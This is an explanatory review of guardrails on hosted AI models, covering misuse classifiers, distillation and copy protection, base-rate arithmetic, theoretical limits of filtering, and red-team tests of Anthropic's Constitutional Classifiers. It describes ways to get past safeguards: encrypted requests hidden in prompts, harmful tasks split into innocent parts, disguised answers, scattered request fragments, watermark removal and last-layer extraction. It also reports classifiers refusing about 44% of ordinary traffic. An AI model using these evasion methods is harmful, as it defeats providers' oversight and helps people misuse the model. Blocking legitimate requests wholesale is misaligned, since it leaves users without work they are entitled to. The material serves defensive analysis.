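# Guardrails on released AI models: preventing misuse and preventing copying

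## What guardrails do after release and how they are measured

A guardrail on an AI model is any measure that limits what users can do with the model after its release. The provider, the company that runs the model and sells or gives access to it, keeps most guardrails on its own servers because users reach the model there, either by typing a request or by using a program that sends one through a software interface (an API). A model that users can reach only in this way is a hosted model. Server-side guardrails have little effect on open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, run and change.

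Providers try to prevent misuse, where a user gets the model's help with something harmful, such as breaking into computer systems or developing a pathogen. They also try to prevent copying, where a user, typically a rival developer, collects the model's answers in bulk and trains another model on them. Written rules forbid both, and the other guardrails exist to enforce those rules. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes how the company bases the training of its Claude models and its enforcement on a usage policy that sets out what users may and may not do. Copying usually falls under the terms of service. In testimony to the US Senate Judiciary Committee, the policy researcher Helen Toner (2026) described how OpenAI, Google and Anthropic each judged the copying they had detected to be a breach of those terms, which makes it a contractual violation.

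### The path of a request

Suppose someone asks a hosted model to look for a security flaw in server software and write code proving that an attacker could exploit it. The request might come from a security engineer or a criminal. It might also come from a rival developer who has no interest in the software but wants to train a new model on the answer because it is a good example of expert programming.

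A provider can check users when they sign up, before they send any requests. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical developer that verifies its customers' identities so that banned users will struggle to open new accounts. Sign-up checks work against both misuse and copying because they do not depend on what the user later asks. They can also allow a provider to loosen restrictions through a trusted access scheme, which gives vetted users, such as security engineers, abilities that are blocked for everyone else. Anthropic's *Safeguards* help pages, for example, list a Cyber Verification Program alongside ordinary identity verification. Sign-up checks can miss people who use a product that another business has built on the API, because those people may have no account with the provider. Anthropic's *API Safeguards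 Tools* encourages such businesses, but does not require them, to send a scrambled user ID with each request, which helps Anthropic trace violations.

Next, a classifier checks the prompt and labels it as allowed or suspect. The classifier can be a separate model or a small probe that reads the main model's internal activity. In Clymer and colleagues' design, it immediately rejects a harmful request and logs the incident. Providers can also respond more mildly. Anthropic can add instructions that steer the model's response, and Swiss IT Magazine's *OpenAI verschärft Sicherheitskonzept für eigene KI-Modelle* reported in December 2025 that OpenAI may redirect a suspicious request to a less capable model. These measures are aimed mainly at misuse. A single prompt from someone trying to copy a model reveals little about its purpose. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*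 (2026) paraphrases one that asks for careful data analysis with complete reasoning, which any analyst might want. It became suspicious only when variations arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts.

If the prompt passes, the model may still refuse. Developers train models to decline certain requests, using examples of good refusals and feedback on the model's answers. Frontier Model Forum's *Implementing Frontier AI Frameworks* acknowledges that this training changes how the model behaves but leaves its underlying abilities in place. Those abilities can therefore still be reached by a jailbreak, an input that gets a model to give help its guardrails should block. Too much of this training makes the model decline ordinary medical questions. Refusal helps a good deal against misuse but very little against copying, because copiers mostly want good answers to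 ordinary requests.

A further classifier can then check the output. It reads the prompt and the answer together, so it can catch a harmful answer to a question that looked innocent. Some classifiers work while the model is still writing, which lets the provider cut an answer off midway. To make copying harder, the provider can control what the answer contains. Many current models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and providers commonly withhold or summarise this reasoning. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* calls it protected reasoning and explains that the steps can contain information missing from the final answer, which makes them valuable training material. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), by the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI, recommends that companies subtly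 alter their answers to suspected copiers to make them less useful as training data. The risk is that a legitimate customer wrongly suspected of copying would get worse answers without being told.

After the model answers, the provider can still review its traffic, which can reveal copying. OpenAI, according to Semafor, uses machine learning and human review to look for users who score the model's responses, try to extract its reasoning or generate large amounts of synthetic data. The NSA, CISA and FBI advice adds cruder signs, such as new accounts that run at maximum usage from the start. Later review also helps detect misuse that a user has split into steps that each look harmless, or spread over several accounts. Anthropic summarises individual interactions and then analyses the summaries for each account. Later review cannot recall an answer already sent, and it requires the provider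 to keep records of conversations that users may not want kept.

The last resort is a ban. In Clymer and colleagues' scheme, repeated suspicious requests lead to a temporary suspension. If they continue, the developer warns the user and then closes the account, and a human reviews the worst cases and reports them to the authorities. Bans can help against both misuse and copying, but how well they work depends on the sign-up check. Copiers often buy access through a proxy network, a reseller's pool of accounts that hides who is using the model, and Anthropic found that when it banned one account in such a pool, a new one replaced it.

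The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* sorts these measures into access safeguards, which keep people from using the model, and system safeguards, which limit what people with access can obtain from it. It also includes maintenance safeguards, which are not part of handling any single request but keep the other safeguards effective as attackers learn. In Clymer and colleagues' hypothetical example, the developer pays for reports of new jailbreaks and retrains its model and classifiers on them every 24 hours.

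### Distillation, and why copying is a safety matter

Developers usually copy a model through distillation, which means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. The developer first collects prompts. As the Washington think tank CNAS (2026) explains, it can target particular skills through what it asks and how often. The developer then sends the prompts to the teacher and stores the answers, along with any reasoning it can get. Finally, it trains the student on these pairs of prompts and answers, adjusting the student's parameters until the student responds to such prompts much as the teacher did.

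Distillation does not require access to the teacher model's internals. A commentary from the legal research group LawAI objects to calling it "theft" because the distiller downloads neither parameters nor source code. Theft in the strict sense, where an intruder takes the parameter files, is a problem for a company's security staff, and the AI Security Institute leaves it out of its principles for guardrails. Researchers also use the wider term "model extraction" for any attempt to reproduce a model's parameters or abilities by querying it.

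Distillation is an ordinary and useful technique. *Antidistillation Sampling* (2025) traces recognition of its potential at least as far back as the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber, followed by work from Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues, and notes that OpenAI offers distillation as a service. Developers use it mostly to make smaller versions of their own models. For example, Black Forest Labs distilled its premium image generator into smaller open-weight models, according to CNAS. Small models cost less to run, respond faster and can work on a user's own device, according to Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief* (2026). A company distilling its own model can also train the student on the teacher's internal activity, which outsiders cannot see.

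Adversarial distillation is distillation without permission from the teacher model's provider. It is hard to detect because the training itself may be identical to permitted distillation. As the Frontier Model Forum concedes, people have benign reasons to ask a model to explain its reasoning, grade another model's work or produce synthetic data, and copiers make the same requests.

Student models mostly cannot inherit their teachers' guardrails, so copying is more than a commercial dispute. Identity checks, classifiers and bans run on the provider's servers and are not part of the answers that a copier collects. Refusals could in principle carry over, but only if the training data contains them, and a collection of solved programming problems contains few. The student may therefore gain the teacher's abilities without its safeguards. OpenAI gives the example of an adversary who distils a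 model's skill in computer security and then uses the student for attacks that the original would have refused to assist. The company adds that harmless coding answers may be enough, because the skills a defender uses to find flaws are also useful to an attacker.

The argument establishes only a possibility, because a student's developer can add its own safeguards, and experiments are needed to measure how much dangerous ability a student gains from the answers. Sokhansanj (2026), in *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic*, urges policymakers to ask how much distillation contributes to the threat before they restrict anything. According to Toner, the copying campaigns that providers have reported were meant to produce direct competitors to the providers' products, so a provider that warns of unguarded students is also defending its market. The warning may still be true, but the provider's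 interest in it is a reason to seek independent evidence.

### Two error rates, and the rarity of misuse

Most tests of guardrails report the attack success rate, the false positive rate, or both. The attack success rate is the share of attacks that get what the attacker wanted. The false positive rate is the share of legitimate requests that a guardrail flags or blocks. A provider can usually improve one rate by making the other worse, because many classifiers give each request a score and the provider chooses the score at which to act.

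An attack success rate means little unless we know what counts as an attempt. If attempts are independent and each has a 1% chance of success, an attacker who makes 100 of them has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Clymer and colleagues therefore propose measuring effort. They would have a red team, people whose job is to defeat the guardrail, work through a list of harmful requests, grade each answer from 0 (no help) to 1 (as helpful as the model without guardrails), and plot the requests fulfilled against the time spent. Bans would count as extra time, which a separate team would estimate by trying to get around the identity checks. This method still doesn't measure harm in the world. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) criticizes red-team exercises for ending as soon as harmful content appears, and their reports for rarely comparing the results with what the same person could have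 done with an ordinary web search.

Although the false positive rate is easier to define, it is also easier to misread. In an invented example, a service receives 10 million requests, of which 100 are misuse. A classifier catches 95% of the misuse and wrongly flags 0.05% of the other requests.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Legitimate | about 5,000 | about 9,994,900 | 9,999,900 |
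| Total | about 5,095 | about 9,994,905 | 10,000,000 |

Of about 5,095 flagged requests, only 95, or 1.9%, are misuse, even though the classifier wrongly flags only about one legitimate request in 2,000. Statisticians call this a base-rate effect. If *p* is the share of requests that are misuse, *d* the share of misuse that the classifier catches and *f* the false positive rate, then the share of flags that are correct is *pd* / (*pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*). When *p* is one in 100,000, (1 − *p*)*f* is much larger than *pd*. Perfect detection would raise the share of correct flags only to 2.0%, while cutting the false positive rate to a tenth of its current value would raise it to 16%.

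These figures may be acceptable for automatic blocking. The provider stops 95 dangerous answers and annoys 5,000 people, most of whom can rephrase and carry on. But if every flag came from a different user, a provider that banned users automatically after one flag would expel about 53 legitimate customers for each misuser. Waiting for repeated flags helps a great deal if the errors are random. A legitimate user who sends 100 requests then has about a 5% chance of at least one false flag, but only about a 0.1% chance of two or more.

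Errors are not random, however, because some users, such as security engineers, send suspicious-looking requests all day. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI and Anthropic AI Tools Restrict Users Trying to Remove Surveillance Ads* reports one user's claim that OpenAI banned him after he used its coding tool to examine Samsung televisions. An OpenAI engineer responded that reverse-engineering devices should not by itself lead to a ban, and called the blocks largely accidental. A rule about repeated flags gives people like these little protection, so they have to rely on vetting or appeals.

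The same numbers make it hard for people to review every flag. If a service receives 10 million requests a day and flags 5,095 of them, reviewing each flag for five minutes would take about 425 hours, which would fill the eight-hour shifts of some 53 people. Nearly all the requests they read would be innocent and private, and they would never see the five missed requests. In practice, a provider has to rank the flags by severity or by account and have its reviewers read only the highest-ranked ones.

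The calculation is somewhat different for copying, because a copier needs volume and so leaves far more than 100 traces. The difficulty is then telling a copier from a heavy user. According to the Russian-language news report *Anthropic начала массово блокировать платящих пользователей при попытках обучения или дообучения* (2026), a doctoral student in Hong Kong said that Anthropic's systems mistook his automated research on an open-weight model for training a competitor and cut off his sessions. Anthropic had not commented, and nobody has confirmed his account. It still illustrates how a false positive could occur, since a researcher may do much of what a copier does for his own reasons.

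### Kinds of evidence and who produces them

Evidence on whether guardrails work comes in six kinds, and the people who produce it differ from one kind to the next.

| Kind of evidence | What it consists of | Who mostly produces it |
|---|---|---|
| Theory | Proofs about what a filter or a copy protection can achieve under stated assumptions | Academic computer scientists |
| Red-team tests | People or programs try to defeat a guardrail, in the stronger tests adapting to it as they go | Providers, outside testers they engage, bounty hunters, government institutes |
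| Laboratory experiments | Researchers train students on a teacher's outputs, with and without a protection | Universities, some providers |
| Before-and-after measurements | A company compares attacks or copying before and after it changes a guardrail | Providers |
| Case reports | Accounts of particular misuse, copying campaigns or mistaken bans on live services | Providers, government agencies, journalists, users |
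| Open-weight experiments | Researchers test or remove guardrails on models they run themselves | Universities, government institutes, independent researchers |

Providers produce most of the data on live services because they hold the logs. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) estimates the effect of the company's new methods on copying of its model, and OpenAI tests its protections with its own automated attackers. Outsiders cannot rerun either measurement. A provider can estimate how many of its flags are mistaken by having people read a sample of them, but it cannot count the misuse it failed to flag. A figure such as the 95% in the example therefore has to come from tests in which someone planted a known amount of misuse. The AI Security Institute recommends that third parties either gather such evidence themselves or assess what the developer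 has gathered, but accepts that some details are too commercially sensitive to share with all of them.

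## Theoretical limits of filtering and copy protection

A proof about filters or copy protection applies to every guardrail that meets its assumptions, including those nobody has built yet. Its importance for a real service depends on whether the service meets those assumptions, so most of this section is about them.

### Filters weaker than the model they guard

A filter that checks every prompt has to use much less computing power than the model it protects. If it were just as capable, the provider could offer users the filter instead of the model, and would then need something to guard the filter. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proved that for some possible language models, no filter that runs much faster than the model can tell harmful prompts from innocent ones. The proof assumes that the filter must let innocent prompts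 through, since otherwise it could block everything.

The proof assumes that time-lock puzzles exist. A time-lock puzzle is a problem that someone can set quickly but that takes a long, predictable time to solve, even with many computers working in parallel. In a version from 1996, the setter multiplies two large prime numbers to get *N* and picks another number, *r*. The solver has to square *r* a total of *t* times, keeping only the remainder after division by *N* at each step. Each squaring needs the result of the one before, so extra computers do not help. The setter can use the two primes to reach the same result in far fewer steps. Nobody has proved that there is no shortcut for a solver who does not know the primes, so the existence of time-lock puzzles remains an assumption.

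In Ball and colleagues' construction, an attacker encrypts a harmful request, using the solution of such a puzzle as the key. The puzzle and the encrypted request together look like a string of random digits. Language models generate text partly at random, so the attacker can use this string as the source of randomness for a simple text generator. The resulting prompt looks just like the generator's usual prompts. The guarded model recovers the string from the prompt, solves the puzzle, decrypts the request and answers it. A filter could try the same steps, but it would run out of time before it solved the puzzle, and without the solution it can't tell the prompt from a harmless one.

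If the attacker and the model share a secret key, the attacker does not need the puzzle, and even a much more powerful filter fails. Ball and colleagues also proved a limit on filters that check answers, which applies even when the filter has more computing power than the model. In that proof, however, an answer's harmfulness depends on a hidden message that only a hypothetical "harmfulness oracle" can uncover, whereas in an ordinary case of misuse an expert could read the answer and recognise the danger.

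These theorems show that unfilterable models can exist, but not that any provider has released one. Ball and colleagues accept that their model may behave in a contrived way, but reply that contrived weaknesses tend to become real ones. They cite a 2016 theft of more than $60 million from programs on the Ethereum blockchain, which exploited a flaw that had once seemed purely theoretical. The example is a good reason for caution, but it doesn't show how likely a particular provider's model is to have such a weakness. The theorem about prompts also does not rule out two defences. A separate check on the output could still catch a harmful answer written in plain language. A provider could also use a probe that reads the model's internal activity, since the theorem covers only filters without full access to the model's internals.

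*LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) presents an argument with less exotic assumptions. It assumes only that the model follows instructions well and that the user asks for the answer in a code the user can reverse. If a filter checks only the output and does not have the code, any innocent text could be a harmful answer in disguise, so blocking every disguised version would mean blocking everything. Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that this strict result no longer applies if the filter also checks the prompt, where the user may have had to describe the code. That is a good reason for output classifiers to read the prompt and answer together. Doing so may not be enough, because working out what a complicated set of instructions will do can require carrying them out. The general problem is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can solve every case, although this theorem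 strictly applies only to idealised computers with unlimited memory.

### Harmful answers from harmless parts

Even a filter that judged every answer correctly could fail, because some harmful things consist of harmless parts. Ransomware, for example, encrypts a victim's files so that a criminal can demand payment for the key. Many of its functions have legitimate uses, such as encrypting files for backup. In *LLM Censorship*, Glukhov and colleagues describe a user who requests such functions in separate conversations and then combines them. In their notation, the harmful result is *w* = *S*(*e*₁, …, *e*ₙ), where each *e* is a permissible part and *S* is the structure that joins them. The filter can check each *e*, but the user may never mention *S* to the model.

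The user must already know *S* or learn it from somewhere. In the extreme case, the parts are single letters, which no useful filter could forbid, but someone who could put them in the right order would already have the text. The argument is strong when the parts are hard to make and easy to assemble, and Glukhov and colleagues say that the practical risk needs assessing case by case. An experienced programmer may already know how a piece of malware fits together, whereas in a laboratory science, knowing which steps to take and in what order may be most of the difficulty.

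The argument also depends on the filter judging each conversation separately. A provider that reviews whole accounts, as Anthropic does with its summaries, may notice the pattern unless the user spreads the parts over several accounts or companies' models.

In a follow-up, Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*, proposed a way to measure how much an attacker learns from a series of answers. If the attacker's confidence in the correct answer to a forbidden question was *p*₀ before and is *p*₁ afterwards, the leakage is

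*p*₁ × ln(*p*₁ / *p*₀).

The first factor prevents trivial gains from producing a high leakage value. Going from 10% to 90% and going from 0.1% to 0.9% are both ninefold increases, but the leakage is 1.98 in the first case and 0.02 in the second.

One experiment tested this with multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology and chemistry. A small attacking model broke each question into innocent-looking ones, put those to a larger model behind a filter, and used the replies to choose an answer. With Mistral-7B as the attacker, the average leakage on biology questions was 0.95, compared with 0.43 for an automated jailbreak that tried to get the forbidden answer directly. The filter raised about 0.3 flags per attack for the broken-up questions and 1.15 for the jailbreak. In chemistry the leakage was 0.48 against 0.32, a difference that could easily be chance, although a second attacking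 model did clearly better with broken-up questions in both subjects. The experiment shows that a weak model can pick up facts this way, but not that a person could do anything dangerous with them. Someone who already knew the subject would also have had less to gain.

In their 2024 paper, Glukhov and colleagues also prove that preventing leakage makes a model less useful. If a guardrail guarantees that no single answer leaks more than ε, then *k* answers can leak up to *k*ε in total, and possibly more if they depend on one another. A provider that expects many questions therefore has to make ε very small. They describe a simple guardrail that enforces the limit on each answer by returning the model's real answer with probability *t* and a blank otherwise, where *t* is ε divided by the most that any answer could leak. For example, if the most revealing answer would leak 0.5 and the provider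 wants 100 independent answers to leak no more than 0.5 in total, it has to set ε at 0.005. Then *t* is 1%, and honest users get a blank 99 times out of 100.

A better mechanism could reduce this loss but not always remove it. Glukhov and colleagues derived an upper limit on how much an honest user can learn under any guardrail with the guarantee. The limit can be high when the user wants to know something quite different from what attackers want to know, so a historian might lose nothing. It can also be high when the answers push attackers towards harmless conclusions. It is low when the user and the attackers want much of the same knowledge, so a vaccine researcher might lose a great deal.

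The trade-off applies to guardrails with a guaranteed limit on leakage, which most real guardrails lack. Such a limit is hard to calculate exactly because it depends on what every possible attacker already believes. The proof also relies on counting questions per attacker, which a provider can do only if it can tell when several accounts belong to one person.

### Repeated attempts

The earlier example, in which 100 attempts at 1% each gave a 63% chance of success, is one case of a general formula. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p* and the attempts are independent, all *n* of them fail with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The chance of at least one success is therefore

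1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

If each attempt has a probability *p* = 0.2% of succeeding, someone who makes 1,000 attempts has an 86% chance of succeeding at least once. If the provider bans the user after 10 attempts, the chance falls to 2%. To get the same result without a ban, the provider would have to improve its filter enough to cut *p* a hundredfold, to about 0.002%.

The ban works only if the attacker cannot come back. Someone with 100 accounts can make 10 attempts from each, which restores the full 1,000 attempts and the 86% chance of success. On average, the attacker would use about 50 accounts before succeeding. Those accounts would cost a trivial $50 at $1 each, but $5,000 if identity checks raised the price to $100. The ban and the sign-up check are therefore much more effective together than separately, and proxy networks weaken both by replacing banned accounts.

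In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) considered limiting certain kinds of query to defend against copying. They concluded that a provider would have to pool records of all its users' queries to stop one person from posing as many, which could create significant privacy risks.

The independence assumption is doubtful, and the formula can overstate or understate the share of attackers who eventually succeed. Suppose one attacker in ten has a method that works 2% of the time, while the other nine have methods that never work. The average success rate is still 0.2%, but after 1,000 attempts each, only about 10% of the attackers have succeeded. In general, the formula overstates the share if attackers differ in skill but each one's chance stays fixed. It can understate the share if attackers learn from their failures, which raises *p*, though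 providers may lower it again by retraining the classifier. A single average success rate from a test is not enough to tell which case applies. The tester would also have to report how success varied between attackers and over time.

### What outputs reveal about a model

Copying raises a different problem, because an answer can be harmless and still contain information about the model that produced it. The clearest example is a logistic model, a simple formula that turns a list of inputs into a probability. A bank might use one to estimate whether a borrower will repay a loan. With *d* inputs, the model has *d* weights and one further number, the bias *b*. It calculates

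*z* = *w*₁*x*₁ + … + *w*_d*x*_d + *b*

and returns the probability 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ). Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, pointed out that anyone who receives the exact probability *f* can undo the last step, since *z* = ln(*f* / (1 − *f*)). Each answer then gives one linear equation in *d* + 1 unknowns, so *d* + 1 suitably chosen queries reveal the whole model. The queries must be different enough that no equation follows from the others.

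An invented model with two inputs takes three queries:

| Inputs (*x*₁, *x*₂) | Probability returned | *z* | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 26.9% | −1 | *b* = −1 |
| (1, 0) | 88.1% | 2 | *w*₁ = 3 |
| (0, 1) | 37.8% | −0.5 | *w*₂ = 0.5 |

Tramèr and colleagues tested this on models they had trained themselves to stand in for a victim's. They needed 41 queries on average and at most 113, which would have cost less than $0.10 at Google's prices. The number of queries did not depend on how much data the model was trained on, so a model that was expensive to train could be as cheap to copy as a simple one with the same number of inputs.

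Returning only a yes or no makes a model harder to copy but does not prevent copying. For some types of model, researchers could still match more than 99% of the original's answers, but they needed up to 100 times as many queries. The copying method does not carry over directly to modern language models, which have far more parameters and are not linear. Even a small neural network with 2,225 parameters took about 11,000 queries to copy almost perfectly.

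Carlini and colleagues recovered part of several production language models. A language model's last layer turns a list of internal numbers into a much longer list of scores, one for each possible next token (a word or piece of a word). One version of Meta's LLaMA, for instance, turns 4,096 numbers into 32,000 scores. Because the long list is computed from the short one, the scores follow patterns that reveal the length of the short list, called the model's width, and, with enough queries, the layer itself. For under $20, the researchers recovered the final layer of two OpenAI models, ada and babbage, although queries can't determine which coordinates the model uses for its internal numbers. They also found the width of GPT-3.5 Turbo, one of the models behind ChatGPT at the time. OpenAI had given permission for the tests and confirmed that the widths were right.

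The attack relied on two features that let users see or adjust the probabilities of individual tokens. After Carlini and colleagues reported it, OpenAI and Google changed their interfaces to block it or make it more expensive. Such changes also restrict legitimate customers, some of whom use these features to control a model's output. Among other things, the researchers suggested forbidding the use of both features in the same request, since the attack was ten times cheaper with both. They also suggested adding noise to the scores, which could make the model less useful.

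Someone who has copied only the last layer is still far from having a working model. Carlini and colleagues knew of no obvious way to extend their method to further layers, and saw no immediate practical consequences of learning this one. *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing* (2026) shows that the same kind of data can also reveal a bottleneck just below the final layer, but from this the copier learns only about the model's shape.

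Distillation does not require this precision. A copier wants a student model that performs well on useful tasks and has little reason to care whether its parameters match the teacher's. Providers can withhold probabilities and hide reasoning, but they cannot withhold the final answer, because that is what customers pay for. The theory does not establish how many answers a copier needs or how good the student will be.

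### Removing provenance marks

A provider that cannot stop copying may still try to prove that it happened, for example by placing a provenance mark in the model's outputs, a statistical signal that the provider can later detect with a secret key. Most of the theory concerns watermarks, which identify a particular text or image as a model's work. *Watermarks in the Sand* (Zhang, Edelman and colleagues, 2023) calls a watermark strong if no attacker with realistic computing power can remove it without making the output noticeably worse, and proves that strong watermarks are impossible under two assumptions.

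To remove a watermark, the attacker must be able to judge whether a changed answer is as good as the original, and to make small random changes that fairly often preserve quality and can eventually lead to a wide range of other good answers. The proof relies on the detector having a low false positive rate, which means it must treat most good answers as unmarked. The attacker keeps making small changes and rejects any that lower the quality. After enough changes, the answer is close to a random choice from all the good ones and no longer depends on the secret key. The attacker doesn't need the key or any knowledge of how the watermark works.

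Zhang and colleagues argue that attackers can usually meet both assumptions. Checking an answer tends to be easier than writing one, and a small open-weight model can suggest the changes. If a question has only one acceptable answer, the attacker has nothing to change, but the provider cannot watermark that answer either. In tests on three text watermarks, the method lowered each watermark's average detection score below the usual threshold, while GPT-4 judged the changed texts only slightly worse.

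The theorem's implications for copying are less clear. A copier might have to remove the mark from hundreds of thousands of answers, changing each one many times. It may also be unable to check the quality of the changed answers if they are expert work that a weaker model cannot judge. The copier could ask the original model to judge them, but would then have to send many more queries to the provider it is trying to avoid. The theorem is also about finding a mark in one output, whereas a provider looking for a copy would test a student trained on many outputs, where a faint signal might add up. Experiments are needed to determine whether marks survive that training.

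The methods behind durable watermarks could also help attackers evade guardrails. Ball and colleagues considered guardrails that rewrite suspicious prompts before the model receives them, which is meant to destroy any hidden instructions. They proved that this rewriting can fail if some watermark would survive the same edits, because an attacker could hide a request the way a provider hides a watermark.

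### Raising the cost

Defenders can accept all of these results and still think guardrails are worthwhile. The proofs rule out perfect protection, but a guardrail may only need to make an attack difficult or slow. Glukhov and colleagues argue similarly in *LLM Censorship* that security practitioners often face problems with no complete solution and manage them by controlling access and monitoring users. Zhang and colleagues likewise say that weak watermarks, which survive only certain kinds of editing, can make misuse harder even though they will not stop a determined attacker.

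The repetition formula roughly illustrates how this could work. If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability *p*, the first success takes 1/*p* attempts on average. Cutting *p* from 2% to 0.2% raises that average from 50 attempts to 500, or from 50 minutes to more than eight hours at one minute per attempt. Cutting *p* again to 0.02% raises it to about 83 hours. In Clymer and colleagues' hypothetical example, the developer updates its guardrails every 24 hours, so the attacker would face three updates in that time, and any of them might undo the attacker's progress.

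This defence is weakest when one success is enough and other people can reuse it. Finding a universal jailbreak may take weeks, but anyone who reads about it can then use it with almost no effort until the provider responds. If an answer helps someone build a weapon, a later fix does not remove the information they already have. The defence works better against copiers because they need many answers, so even a little extra time or money per answer adds up, and a delay of a few months can leave them with a copy of a model that its provider has already replaced.

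## Red-team tests of refusals and classifiers

To test a guardrail that works by making attacks slow and expensive, someone has to attack it and record how much time and effort that takes. Providers, outside specialists and government institutes have done this for the refusals that developers train into a hosted model and the classifiers they place around it. Most of these tests concern chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons or computer hacking, where providers fear the gravest misuse.

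### How a hosted model withholds help

Without refusal training, a capable model will answer almost any request. Researchers call this a helpful-only model and often keep one for testing, to see how much help an attacker would get if every guardrail failed.

Older refusal training teaches a model either to answer fully or to refuse. This works when a request is clearly harmless or clearly harmful, but much of biology and computer security lies in between. A question about how a toxin damages the body could come from a nurse or a poisoner. OpenAI now aims for what it calls safe completions, judging the answer as well as the request. The model might describe the toxin's symptoms and treatment but leave out anything about producing it. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published with the company's flagship model in September, reports the share of answers that contain nothing its policies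 forbid. A model could get a perfect score by refusing every request, so OpenAI also measures how often the model refuses harmless ones.

OpenAI trained Astra to work with more than one refusal boundary. Accounts that the company considers high-risk get a stricter version, which refuses most dual-use computer security requests, meaning those that could help either a defender or an attacker.

A classifier adds a check that does not depend on the model's own judgment. OpenAI trains its refusals separately from its classifiers, so that a weakness in one is less likely to appear in the other. The drawback is the extra compute, because a classifier is usually a language model itself and has to process everything the user and the model write.

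A linear probe takes far less computation. As a language model processes text, each layer produces a long list of numbers, called activations, for every token. The probe puts these numbers into the same formula as the logistic model described earlier, which gives a probability that the text is harmful. The main model computes the activations anyway, so the probe adds almost no computation.

OpenAI uses activation probes in Astra for higher-risk cases. If the activations suggest that harmful text is coming, the system pauses the answer while a separate check reads it, then blocks the answer or lets it continue. OpenAI also uses fast classifiers to scan every conversation for sensitive topics. These pass relevant conversations to a slower reasoning model, which can block the response.

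### Anthropic's first Constitutional Classifiers

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic turns written rules into classifiers. The researchers began with a "constitution", a list of permitted and restricted kinds of content. For chemical weapons, it permitted explanations of high-school chemistry and restricted advice on acquiring controlled chemicals. A helpful-only model then wrote questions covering the categories and answered them. The researchers varied these examples by translating them, paraphrasing them and applying known jailbreak techniques, and had a model invent further attacks.

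One classifier was trained on prompts and another on outputs. After every token, the output classifier estimates how likely the complete answer is to be harmful, and the system stops the answer if the estimate passes a threshold. To cover a new danger, a developer can edit the rules and generate new examples. The permitted categories are essential because they teach the classifier not to block harmless chemistry.

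To test the system, Anthropic ran a bug bounty, a scheme that pays outsiders for the flaws they find. It invited 405 of 800 applicants, and about 183 actively took part. They tried to find one jailbreak that would make a guarded Claude 3.5 Sonnet answer ten CBRN questions, and Anthropic offered up to $15,000 per report. Anthropic described the system's architecture to them and, for most of the programme, let them revise a report once after learning which answers had passed.

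A language model graded the answers against lists of key facts drawn from a helpful-only model's responses. An answer passed if it scored at least half the helpful-only model's average. The researchers estimated the total effort at 4,720 hours, based on usage logs and participants' own reports. The 90% confidence interval was 3,242 to 7,417 hours, so they claim only "over 3,000".

Participants submitted 113 reports. None contained answers to all ten questions at the half-detail standard, although nine contained answers to more than six. When the researchers required as much detail as the helpful-only model gave, no report contained answers to more than five questions, and no participant had answers to more than six across all their reports. One report had seemed to succeed, but it relied on a programming error that let up to 128 tokens through after the classifier flagged the answer. Attackers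 can exploit a failure in any part of the system, so testers need to attack the whole service, not just the classifier.

The guarded model also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service. Hardly anyone would pay for such a model. The bounty therefore showed that classifiers could withstand a serious attack if the provider ignored how many legitimate requests they blocked.

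To measure what each guardrail contributed, Sharma and colleagues ran a tenth of the participants' queries through different versions of the system. Even the helpful-only model, which had no guardrails, had an attack success rate of only about 16%, probably because participants had reworded the questions so much that the answers no longer matched the grading lists. The rate was 14% for a model with refusal training, 2% when a prompt classifier was added, and 0.5% when an output classifier was added as well.

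The researchers then built a more usable version that covered only chemical weapons. They tested it on 5,681 jailbreak attempts whose techniques were absent from its training examples. The model refused 14% of them without classifiers and more than 95% with them. On a sample of 5,000 Claude.ai conversations, the classifiers raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations. They also added 23.7% to the computation needed to run the model.

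The 3,000 hours and the 0.38% describe different systems. Bounty participants had not attacked the version with few refusals, which was tested with ready-made jailbreak attempts that could not adapt to it. An improved version for all CBRN subjects would have refused about 1.74% of traffic. Anthropic later invited the public to attack a guarded model in a demonstration, and some participants got past its safeguards.

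Even so, partial success may not be enough for an attacker. Sharma and colleagues imagine a weapon that takes many steps to make, with a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer about each. For ten steps, the chance of getting all ten answers would be 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%. The calculation assumes the steps are independent and equally hard, and that the attacker gets only one try at each. Someone who can keep trying, or who already knows half the steps, would have a much better chance.

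### Constitutional Classifiers++

Anthropic's researchers then looked for ways around their own design and found two weaknesses (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026, *Constitutional Classifiers++*). An attacker could evade the prompt classifier by scattering parts of a harmful request through a long, innocent-looking prompt and leaving the model to put them together. An attacker could also have the model disguise its answer, for instance by using harmless names for dangerous substances. The output classifier missed some of these disguised answers because it checked the answer without the prompt. In their theoretical work, Glukhov and colleagues had identified the same gap in filters that check only the output.

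Such tricks can make the model less competent. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions, Claude Opus 4 scored 74.2% normally, 32.3% under one attack and 49% under another. An attacker might therefore get past the classifiers and receive bad advice. But one attack lowered the score much less than the other, and a better attack might lower it less still, which is a reason not to rely on this effect for protection.

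To solve this, the researchers used an exchange classifier, which checks the prompt first, then checks the prompt and answer together as the model writes the answer. It took about 50% more compute to run than the older pair of classifiers.

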